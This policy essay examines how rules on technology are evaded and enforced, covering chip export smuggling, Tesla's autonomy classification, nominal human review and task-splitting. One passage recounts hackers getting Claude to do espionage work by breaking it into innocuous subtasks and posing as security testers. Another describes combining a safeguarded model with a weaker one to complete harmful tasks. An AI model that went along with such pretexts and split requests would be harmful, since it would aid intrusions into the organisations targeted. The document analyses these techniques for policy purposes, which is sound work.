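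The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed mandatory location checks for advanced chips. In December 2025, Nvidia announced that it had developed software for such checks, which customers could choose to install.

Knowing a chip's location would help to enforce a ban on sending chips to China, but it would not show who was using the chip over the internet. Under the data-centre rule of November 2026, a chip can stay in Malaysia and still need a licence because of the customers it serves, so officials will have to examine contracts and customer records. A rule on an AI agent's conduct has the same problem, since knowing where the agent runs does not show whom it paid or who approved the payment.

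### Agreements with no oversight

Many governments have signed arms control agreements without any means of checking compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, used a database at Uppsala University to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can verify what states report. At the next, states report on themselves, and below that they can only raise concerns with each other. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight.

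The figure counts agreements rather than weapons, so a pact between two neighbours counts as much as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The trend may matter more for AI, since governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Wan and colleagues conclude that such agreements need rivals who trust each other and also have a great deal to lose from undetected cheating.

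States sometimes obey rules that nobody checks. Gubrud and Altmann point to the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect even though the bans have no compliance measures. An army gives up little by avoiding those weapons. Autonomous drones could react faster than an enemy's and keep fighting when jamming cuts them off from their operators, so states would be much more tempted to cheat on a ban on them.

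## How the two kinds of rule are evaded

Some companies and armies break rules in secret, but others avoid them openly by changing what they do, or how they describe it, so that the wording no longer applies. Nvidia did this when it redesigned chips to fall just below an export threshold. A company that runs AI can get around a limit on autonomy by declaring a lower level or by adding a human whose approval is little more than a formality. It can get around a ban on an action by splitting the action into parts or renaming it.

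### Declaring a lower level

California requires a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads or use them commercially. The rule applies from level 3 of the J3016 scale, so a level 2 car, whose driver must watch the road, does not need a permit. In October 2020 Tesla began letting selected customers try software that steers through city streets, as part of a package called "Full Self-Driving". If the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had classified these cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, according to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022).

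Tesla told the department that the software was level 2. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes a letter from November 2020 in which the company listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including emergency vehicles, construction zones and road debris. Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* reproduces part of a December letter in which Tesla wrote that even the final version would stay at level 2, and that it did not expect any change that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task.

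Widen and Koopman (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, argued that states should classify Tesla's software as level 3 or 4. Their shorter JURIST essay, *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), sets out the reasoning. J3016 grades a feature by what its maker designed it to do, so a level 4 system under test is still level 4, even if a test driver has to supervise it. Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". If that person doesn't have to act, they don't have to watch the road or take over after a failure, which matches level 4. If they did have to take over, the system would be level 3, and California's rules would still apply.

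Widen and Koopman also found that Tesla had worded its letters carefully. The November letter covered what the software could do at the time, not what Tesla meant it to do. The December letter gave a level for the "final release", which Tesla might never issue.

In a filing to another Californian regulator, Tesla (2025) pointed out that state law excludes driver-assistance systems that cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". On this reading, the law classifies a car by what it can do now, and software that fails to detect a fire engine clearly can't drive alone.

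An unfinished system almost always needs a human driver. Smith (2021), a law professor who had made the same complaint about Uber five years earlier, argued that California's testing rules must cover such systems, because otherwise the category of "testing with a driver" would contain nothing. This seems right, since on Tesla's reading a company would need a testing permit only once its system could drive unsupervised, when much of the most dangerous testing would be over.

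#### What the department did

By January 2022 the department was "revisiting" its decision not to regulate the software, according to Hawkins, a reporter for The Verge. But the case it brought was about Tesla's advertising. Widen and Koopman had foreseen that it might be, because if Tesla denied that it meant to build a self-driving system, its marketing was misleading.

Tesla's lawyers said at a 2024 hearing that "capabilities" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). That is hard to reconcile with a letter promising that the final version would remain level 2, but the two statements don't quite contradict each other, because the letter concerned one feature and Tesla could add a more autonomous one later.

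The department ruled against Tesla in December 2025. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, either when the advertisements appeared or when the department ruled. The finding therefore did not bring the software under the testing rules and, if anything, supported Tesla's account of what the cars could do.

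An administrative judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars, but the California DMV instead gave the company 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot". Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 it avoided any suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing, as *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (California DMV, 2026) reports. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a similar result in Europe, where Full Self-Driving became "Tesla Assisted Driving" that October.

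The name change did not affect what Tesla had to report. The company runs a ride service in the San Francisco area and told the state in October 2025 that it had completed over 40,000 rides in California, almost all using the software at some point (Tesla, 2025). An official of the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates such services, said that Tesla held the same type of permit as a limousine company and did not have to file autonomous-vehicle reports (Electrek, *California regulator confirms Tesla is 'not operating an autonomous vehicle service'*, 2026).

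Tesla's competitor Waymo, which does file quarterly reports, asked the Commission to require them from level 2 ride services too. Tesla objected that this would confuse two different technologies, and noted that a federal agency already collects reports of serious crashes involving level 2 cars. But the quarterly reports also cover miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

#### The new definition

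The California DMV adopted new regulations in April 2026. The older definition, quoted in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covered technology that "has the capability" of driving without a human controlling or monitoring it. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* now defines a vehicle as autonomous if it is "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at level 3 or above. A test vehicle's status does not depend on whether a person monitors it and stands ready to take over.

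The California DMV may use any relevant information to decide a vehicle's level of automation, including demonstrations, reports from other agencies and media coverage. A chief executive's public promises could therefore be used as evidence against a letter from the company's lawyers that claims a lower level. The draft definition in California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) required a test vehicle to be "operated solely by the manufacturer", which would have excluded cars driven by Tesla's customers. The department removed those words from the final definition.

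The chair of the Geneva weapons talks rejected definitions based on design intent because they would have let makers of capable weapons avoid the rules. California had the opposite problem, since a definition based only on capability let makers of unfinished systems do so. A definition that covers systems meeting either test deals with both problems. Tesla could still argue that it designed the present feature for level 2 and will use a different one to reach higher levels. In August 2026 the software was still level 2, although some owners used it for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). The Teamsters union has sued to have California's regulations repealed, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026).

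### Nominal approval

A company can also keep a human in the process but give them almost nothing to do. The best-known rule that can be evaded this way is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it.

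Article 22 of the GDPR sets a single autonomy threshold by covering only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It applies if a bank's software refuses a loan by itself, but if a clerk confirms each refusal, the bank can say that a human decided. The EU data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) try to prevent this. Under the guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

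In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied this test to Uber, which had closed some drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that the employees' role had been much more than symbolic.

#### The SCHUFA judgment

A decision can also pass through two organisations, each of which says the other is responsible. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information. It argued that it had merely supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

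The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because SCHUFA would say it had not decided and the bank would not know how the score worked.

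The judgment makes evasion harder because the machine's influence counts as well as the human's presence. A regulator can measure part of that influence by counting how often bank staff depart from the score. But a low count could mean that staff are ignoring the applications, or that they are reading them carefully and finding that the score is usually right.

#### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends job candidates. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. These duties apply only if the tool serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit this to three situations:

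- the employer relies on the tool's output alone
- the output has more weight than any other criterion
- the output overrules conclusions reached in another way, including by a human

The law applies if an employer gives the software's score a weight of 34% and an interview and a work sample 33% each. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 32% and raises the other two to 34%, the law no longer applies, although the same candidates will nearly always get the job. An employer that doesn't use formal weights can say that its recruiters consider everything.

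For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found bias audits from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such software, or decided that their software did not replace enough discretion for the law to apply. An outsider cannot tell which, and the study's title refers to this problem.

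New York State's comptroller then audited the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in about two years, and its helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law. Weak enforcement explains some of the low compliance, but even better inspectors would have to ask each employer how much its recruiters rely on a score. The city could reduce this problem by applying the law to every tool that ranks candidates, whatever weight the employer gives it.

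#### How well people catch a machine's errors

Even a company that wants real review may not get it, though it could truthfully say that a human made every choice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. People who had no advice, or unbiased advice, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people favoured that race too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the advice even though they rated it as poor.

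Even experts can follow bad advice from an AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases and a chatbot's diagnostic advice to 44 doctors who had all completed training in using AI. Half the doctors received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those fell by roughly 23 percentage points. The study is small and the doctors were not treating real patients, but they also didn't have two hundred other decisions waiting.

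Reviewers do even worse when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) reports an experiment that resembled baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If people who check an agent's work missed rare faults at the same rate, checking 100 projects from an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would take 50 hours but catch the one bad project only 70% of the time. Reviewers would therefore spend about 71 hours for each bad project they caught.

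Airports partly address this problem by sometimes inserting a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, so that a supervisor can see whether the screener notices. A regulator could require a similar test for the payment agent. If a company adds 50 forged invoices a month to the queue and its clerk stops 45, the clerk is probably checking them. The test also resolves the ambiguity in the SCHUFA case, since a careful reviewer and a careless one may both approve 98% of genuine requests, but the careful one will stop far more of the planted errors. However, the planted errors have to resemble real ones, and a company that wants to pass might tip off its clerks.

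### Dividing or renaming the act

People can evade an action-type rule by splitting the forbidden act into parts that are each permitted. If the payment agent must stop for review after paying out £10,000, its owner could have two agents pay £6,000 each. A ban on helping people break into computers is harder to evade this way, but many steps of a break-in, such as finding out what software a company uses, are also ordinary work.

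Renaming works by describing the act as something permitted, as when a thief claims to be a security tester.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a case that combined both methods. Hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic believes the Chinese government sponsored them. The hackers gave Claude small tasks that looked harmless without the wider context, and told it that it was working for a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude did 80–90% of the work, but the hackers still approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. A rule that only required human approval of consequential actions would have permitted the whole campaign.

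Someone who splits up a task to evade a rule can also spread the parts over several AI models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, used a capable model with strong safeguards for the difficult but harmless parts of a task, and a weaker model with fewer safeguards for the easy but harmful parts. Together, the models succeeded at tasks such as writing vulnerable code far more often than either did alone. If different companies ran the two models, neither company's logs would contain the whole task.

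#### How other areas of law respond

Criminal law covers people who carry out only part of a crime. In England, someone is guilty of an attempt if they do something "more than merely preparatory" while intending to commit the crime. Burglars who force a window are guilty even if they never get inside, but buying a crowbar is not enough. Rules on assistance cover a person who knowingly supplies one part to somebody else. A criminal who gets an unwitting person to do the act, such as a courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel, is usually as guilty as if they had done it themselves. The same principle would suit cases where someone divides a crime among AI agents.

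All these rules depend on proving what someone knew or intended. *Aggregation* rules depend on it less, because they add the parts together. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and must treat several transactions in one day as one if they know the same person is behind them. Deliberately splitting a sum to avoid the report, known as *structuring*, is a crime even if the money comes from a legal source.

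In 1988 a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf tried to pay a casino $100,000 in cash towards a debt. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went to several local banks and bought a cheque for less than $10,000 at each to avoid the report. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting the money this way was illegal. Within months, Congress removed the requirement to prove such knowledge.

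Export officials use aggregation too. American rules let exporters ship some listed goods without a licence if the order is worth less than a set amount. An exporter may not split a larger order to qualify, and its shipments of these goods to one buyer may not exceed twelve times that amount in a year. Officials can enforce the annual limit without proving why anyone placed several small orders. A cap on the payment agent could likewise count all payments by the same company, however many agents it runs.

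Tax law offers a precedent for dealing with evasion by renaming. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory created a company, moved some shares into it and dissolved it six days after creating it, so that she could call the transfer a corporate reorganisation and pay less tax. She had followed the statute's wording, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that a reorganisation with no business purpose did not count as one. A court could similarly ignore the label "security test" if nobody had asked for the test and the supposed testers kept the passwords. The drawback is that honest companies with unusual arrangements would be less certain how a court would treat them.

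Aggregation works for cash because banks report to a single federal office that can combine their records. No comparable office receives reports from AI companies about suspicious requests, so if a person spreads requests across three providers, each provider sees only some of them. Such an office would help, but it would also collect a lot of information about innocent customers. It would still miss anyone who runs an open model on their own computer.

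### What each route costs

A company gives up little by declaring a lower level of autonomy while its system still needs a human. Tesla had to keep a driver in each car anyway, and declaring a lower level let it avoid the reports and permits. California now requires makers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before starting driverless testing, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026) found that Tesla had logged no autonomous test miles in the state for six years in a row.

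Declaring a lower level of autonomy costs a company more once the technology works. Tesla must pay a driver for every ride in California, while Waymo sells over 450,000 rides a week across several cities without drivers. A company that wants to remove the human will eventually have to declare the higher level or break the law.

Nominal approval keeps saving labour for longer. If the payment agent makes 20,000 payments a day, a clerk who approves 200 a minute will finish in 100 minutes. Reading each invoice for two minutes would take about 667 hours, or a full eight-hour day for about 83 clerks. Nominal approval therefore saves the company more than 99% of the labour, and the saving grows with the number of payments. Planted errors would remove much of the saving, because the clerk would have to read the invoices to find them.

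The effort needed to divide an act varies most. Ratzlaf did it in an afternoon with a limousine, whereas the hackers Anthropic reported on had to build a system to hand out the tasks and combine the results. But AI agents are getting better at planning a job, splitting it up and putting the pieces back together, so this route will probably get easier.

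## The enforcement record of chip export controls

Nvidia openly got around the American limits on AI chips by redesigning its products. Smugglers instead buy chips that need a licence and lie about where the chips are going. The limits have applied since October 2022, so we now have four years of evidence, most of it indirect, about how often smugglers succeed.

### How many chips reached China

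Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled, because successful smugglers leave no official record. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview for Georgetown University's CSET, cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

To estimate how many chips are smuggled, researchers start from the more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. These set a minimum, and researchers then use statistical models to guess at the undetected part. The total depends heavily on that guess. If the known schemes moved 50,000 chips, the total is 100,000 if half of all smuggling stays hidden and 500,000 if 90% does. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the think tank CNAS that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand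 chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Trade statistics are a separate way to detect smuggling. A smuggler who ships chips through Malaysia has to hide their destination from Malaysian officials, but has less reason to hide the shipment from Chinese customs. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

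The missing $3.2 billion would correspond to roughly 95,000 chips at about $34,000 per chip, including its share of the server. That price is based on figures in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), which reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. But customs offices often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they seem to be going, so servers built in Malaysia and sold through a third country could account for some of the gap without any smuggling.

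*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research nonprofit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace routes other than Malaysia, including purchases by Chinese universities.

### The prosecutions

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds the same pattern in four federal cases since 2025, with shell companies placing the orders and false paperwork hiding the destination. The table shows four of the main American cases as prosecutors describe them.

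| Case | Goods | Route | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | H100s and other chips | At least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s, plus H100 and H200 shipments that agents stopped | Malaysia and Thailand, through a supposed property company | Four people charged, November 2025 |
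| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | Chips relabelled with the name of a made-up brand | The company and its owner pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Super Micro servers, New York | $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million of which went to China within weeks | A company in Southeast Asia, then unmarked boxes | Three people charged, March 2026, including a co-founder of Super Micro |

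Prosecutors do not always disclose what first led them to a case. In the California case, an American export control officer in Singapore looked for a customer named on an invoice for more than $28 million and could not find it at its address. The payments were also suspicious because they came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, not from the freight companies that received the goods.

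In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors. Electricity use is harder to fake. Grunewald names the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company, and points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, when all of Thailand's data centres together had only a few hundred. At $34,000 a chip, $2.5 billion buys about 74,000 chips, which would draw about 104 megawatts at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling. Anyone who knew the size of the order could have calculated this before the servers shipped.

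Singapore does not enforce American export controls as such, so its prosecutors charged fraud when police suspected local companies of passing servers on. The prosecutors allege that the buyers lied to their suppliers about who would use the servers. One defendant, who has pleaded not guilty, is the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region.

The American cases are weak evidence of what share of smuggling the authorities catch. If the estimate of 450,000 chips is right, the cases in the table with a stated quantity cover about 4% to 18% of the total. The low figure, about 20,000 chips, includes only $510 million of servers from the New York case, while the high figure, about 79,000, includes the full $2.5 billion. Even this range is unreliable, because the estimate of the total is partly based on the same cases.

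### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed rents out Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres, and its customers include the Chinese technology company Alibaba. US officials suspect that some of its chips went to China. According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of its 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but it has not published a count. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

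The case became a political scandal in November 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. The government gave its account on 16 November in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month, American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

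The statement does not mention an episode that The New York Times had reported a week earlier. According to the summary in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators in August 2025 to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, had allowed the company to contact them. The agents refused a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow the rules strictly. The Justice Department then asked the Commerce Department to pause its work. Some officials thought the contact could taint the case, but this sequence does not prove that it caused the pause.

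Singapore's home affairs ministry had a different complaint, that the United States had given little help with Singapore's own investigation, according to Garekar (2026) in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*.

Critics in Washington mostly asked why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List, the Bureau's trade blacklist. The department had reportedly added no company to the list since October 2025. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in the Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony* (2026), called the lack of enforcement "the real scandal". President Trump said of his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it," according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

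The Bureau added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November, 17 months after the visit in Singapore. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the Bureau's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. The Bureau did not find that any diversion had happened, and it did not need such a finding to list the companies.

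This low standard makes the delay hard to defend. Megaspeed already knew of investigators' interest after the June 2025 visit and had already lost Nvidia as a supplier, so a listing would not have tipped it off. A listing at that point would have stopped other American suppliers from selling to it without a licence, whatever happened in the criminal case. Prosecutors had announced no charges by 1 December 2026.

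Congress is still investigating. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked what influence Nvidia had over the case. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" inside the Commerce Department. Mollman's *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (2026) reports that Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December and that the White House still supports him. Singapore is also still investigating, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

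### Staff, budget and penalties

The Bureau had fewer than 600 employees in 2024, who handled both enforcement and licences for every kind of dual-use product. Of its dozen or so officers abroad, reportedly only one covered Southeast Asia. Congress gave the Bureau $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, 23% more than the year before but a twentieth of what Megaspeed's chips cost. Members of both parties have objected to proposed cuts to the Bureau's funding, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

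Better tools could make up for some of the missing staff. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared inspections with location checks that time a chip's reply to a trusted server. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than location checks in any of them. A dummy server could not send that reply. But the checks have serious limits, and Feldgoise would still use inspections to follow up on leads.

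Fines have risen. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that the government has meanwhile slowed its training and outreach for exporters, and that a pending bill could raise fines further. These are some of the largest penalties:

| Company | Year | Penalty | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE | 2018 | $1 billion, plus $400 million suspended | Lying to officials after illegal sales to Iran and North Korea |
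| Seagate | 2023 | $300 million | Selling hard drives to Huawei |
| Applied Materials | 2026 | About $252 million | Sending chipmaking equipment to China's SMIC through South Korea |
| Cadence | 2025 | About $140 million, including criminal penalties | Selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university |

None of these penalties was for smuggling AI chips. The penalized companies were all large, able to pay, and wanted to stay in business, whereas a smuggler's shell company may have no money to pay a penalty and no business to protect.

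The maximum civil fine is usually twice the value of the goods. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that servers with Nvidia's banned B200 chips sold in China for about 50% more than in the United States. At that premium, a smuggler gains up to $50 million on $100 million of chips and risks a fine of up to $200 million. If the fine were the only risk, smuggling would be profitable on average unless the chance of a fine exceeded 25%. The rough detection rates of 4% to 18% are below that. Deterrence therefore has to rely heavily on the threat of prison and of losing the chips.

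### Remote access

A Chinese company can also use banned chips without importing any. It can rent them in a Malaysian data centre, send its data and code over the internet, and download the trained model.

For years this was generally legal, because the Bureau's opinions of 2009 and 2014 applied to rented computing power as well as to software, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips' owner and its ultimate parent only had to be based outside China. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as security, which gave Alibaba considerable leverage over a supplier it did not own.

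In May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is based in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in another country. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that administration officials also disagreed over whether this closed an 18-month gap or restated a rule that had applied all along.

The rule of 19 November 2026 finally addressed rented chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export regulation.

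#### The end-use test

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the limit corresponds to

12,000,000 / 15,830 ≈ 758 chips.

The limit falls between 758 and 759 H100s. H100s usually come eight to a server, so 95 servers would exceed it, and they would draw about a megawatt. If all of Megaspeed's imports had been H100s, they would have amounted to about 179 times the limit.

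The limit applies to the computing power that these customers get, which can be much less than the data centre's total. Suppose a data centre in Norway owns 10,000 H100s, rents 700 to a Chinese company and uses the rest for Norwegian hospitals. The Chinese company gets about 11.1 million TPP, so this test requires no licence. If the company rents another 100, its total rises to about 12.7 million and the exporter of any further chips needs a licence.

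The customers could instead be two Chinese companies with 400 chips each. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes computing power provided to "companies", which suggests adding their computing power together, while Wiley's summary refers to "an entity". Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and how to add up computing power key issues for public comment. The Bureau will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

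If the Norwegian data centre starts below the limit and then takes on more Chinese customers, the change of use can require a licence even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. Exporters also cannot use the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

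#### The five countries

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is based on Lutnick's finding that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Exporters must report any sale that relies on the exception for American-owned buyers.

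The country requirement is much easier to apply than the end-use test, because an exporter only needs to know the destination and the buyer's parent company. But it also covers far more harmless trade. A Brazilian university that wants chips for weather forecasting now has to wait for a licence because other buyers might smuggle their chips.

#### What an enforcer has to know

The end-use test combines a number with a question about who is being served. The number looks precise, but officials can't apply it until they have answered several other questions:

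| Question | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| How many chips does the data centre have, and of what type? | Delivery records and inspections |
| Which other sites count as linked to it? | Network plans and software settings |
| Which customers use how much computing power? | Contracts, bills and usage logs |
| Who ultimately owns each customer? | Company registers in several countries |
| What did the exporter know when it shipped the chips? | Emails and background checks |

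An inspector could answer the first question in an afternoon. Establishing ownership can take months, especially if a Chinese company has arranged for a Singaporean friend to hold the shares of its supposed customer. Exporters can't avoid liability by asking no questions, because American export rules treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. Under the same rules, data centres are also expected to investigate who owns their customers.

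The definition of linked sites affects how easily an operator can avoid the limit. Data centres count together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. An operator could put 700 H100s for Chinese customers in each of ten unconnected buildings and stay below the limit in every one. It could not train one large model on all 7,000, which is the use the Bureau most wants to prevent, but it could still run ten copies of a finished chatbot.

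Sales to China raise a similar problem. The January 2026 licensing policy, published in the Federal Register, requires a Chinese buyer of approved chips to screen its own customers for unauthorised remote users, and caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. The Bureau can check the cap from sales figures, but it depends on the buyer for the screening. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that officials approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared to be vacant.

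### Did the controls slow China down?

Supporters of the controls can point to evidence from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's. The 50% premium is also good evidence that the chips are hard to get, since nobody would pay it otherwise.

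McGuire argues in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that preserving the American lead in AI is critical. On this view, the leaks are a reason to enforce the rules properly, and even a leaky control gains time.

Others argue that the controls mostly changed who sells the chips and where they run. Mills reports that Chinese makers had 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. Those sales pay for Chinese companies' research, and each customer that adapts its software to Huawei's chips becomes harder for Nvidia to win back. Other demand moved to rented servers abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

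Both sides can use that estimate. If the share is 45%, the chips that China got through these two channels increased its computing power by about 80% over what it would otherwise have had (45 / 55). That is a large leak, but the estimate doesn't show how much China would have bought without controls, when its companies could have ordered openly and at normal prices. The market shares have the same limitation, because Chinese makers could have a bigger share of a smaller total.

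There is fairly strong evidence that the controls made chips scarcer and more expensive, but weaker evidence that they slowed the progress of China's AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, but nobody knows how long the gap would have been without the controls. Chinese developers have compensated for the shortage by training more efficiently and learning from the answers of American models.

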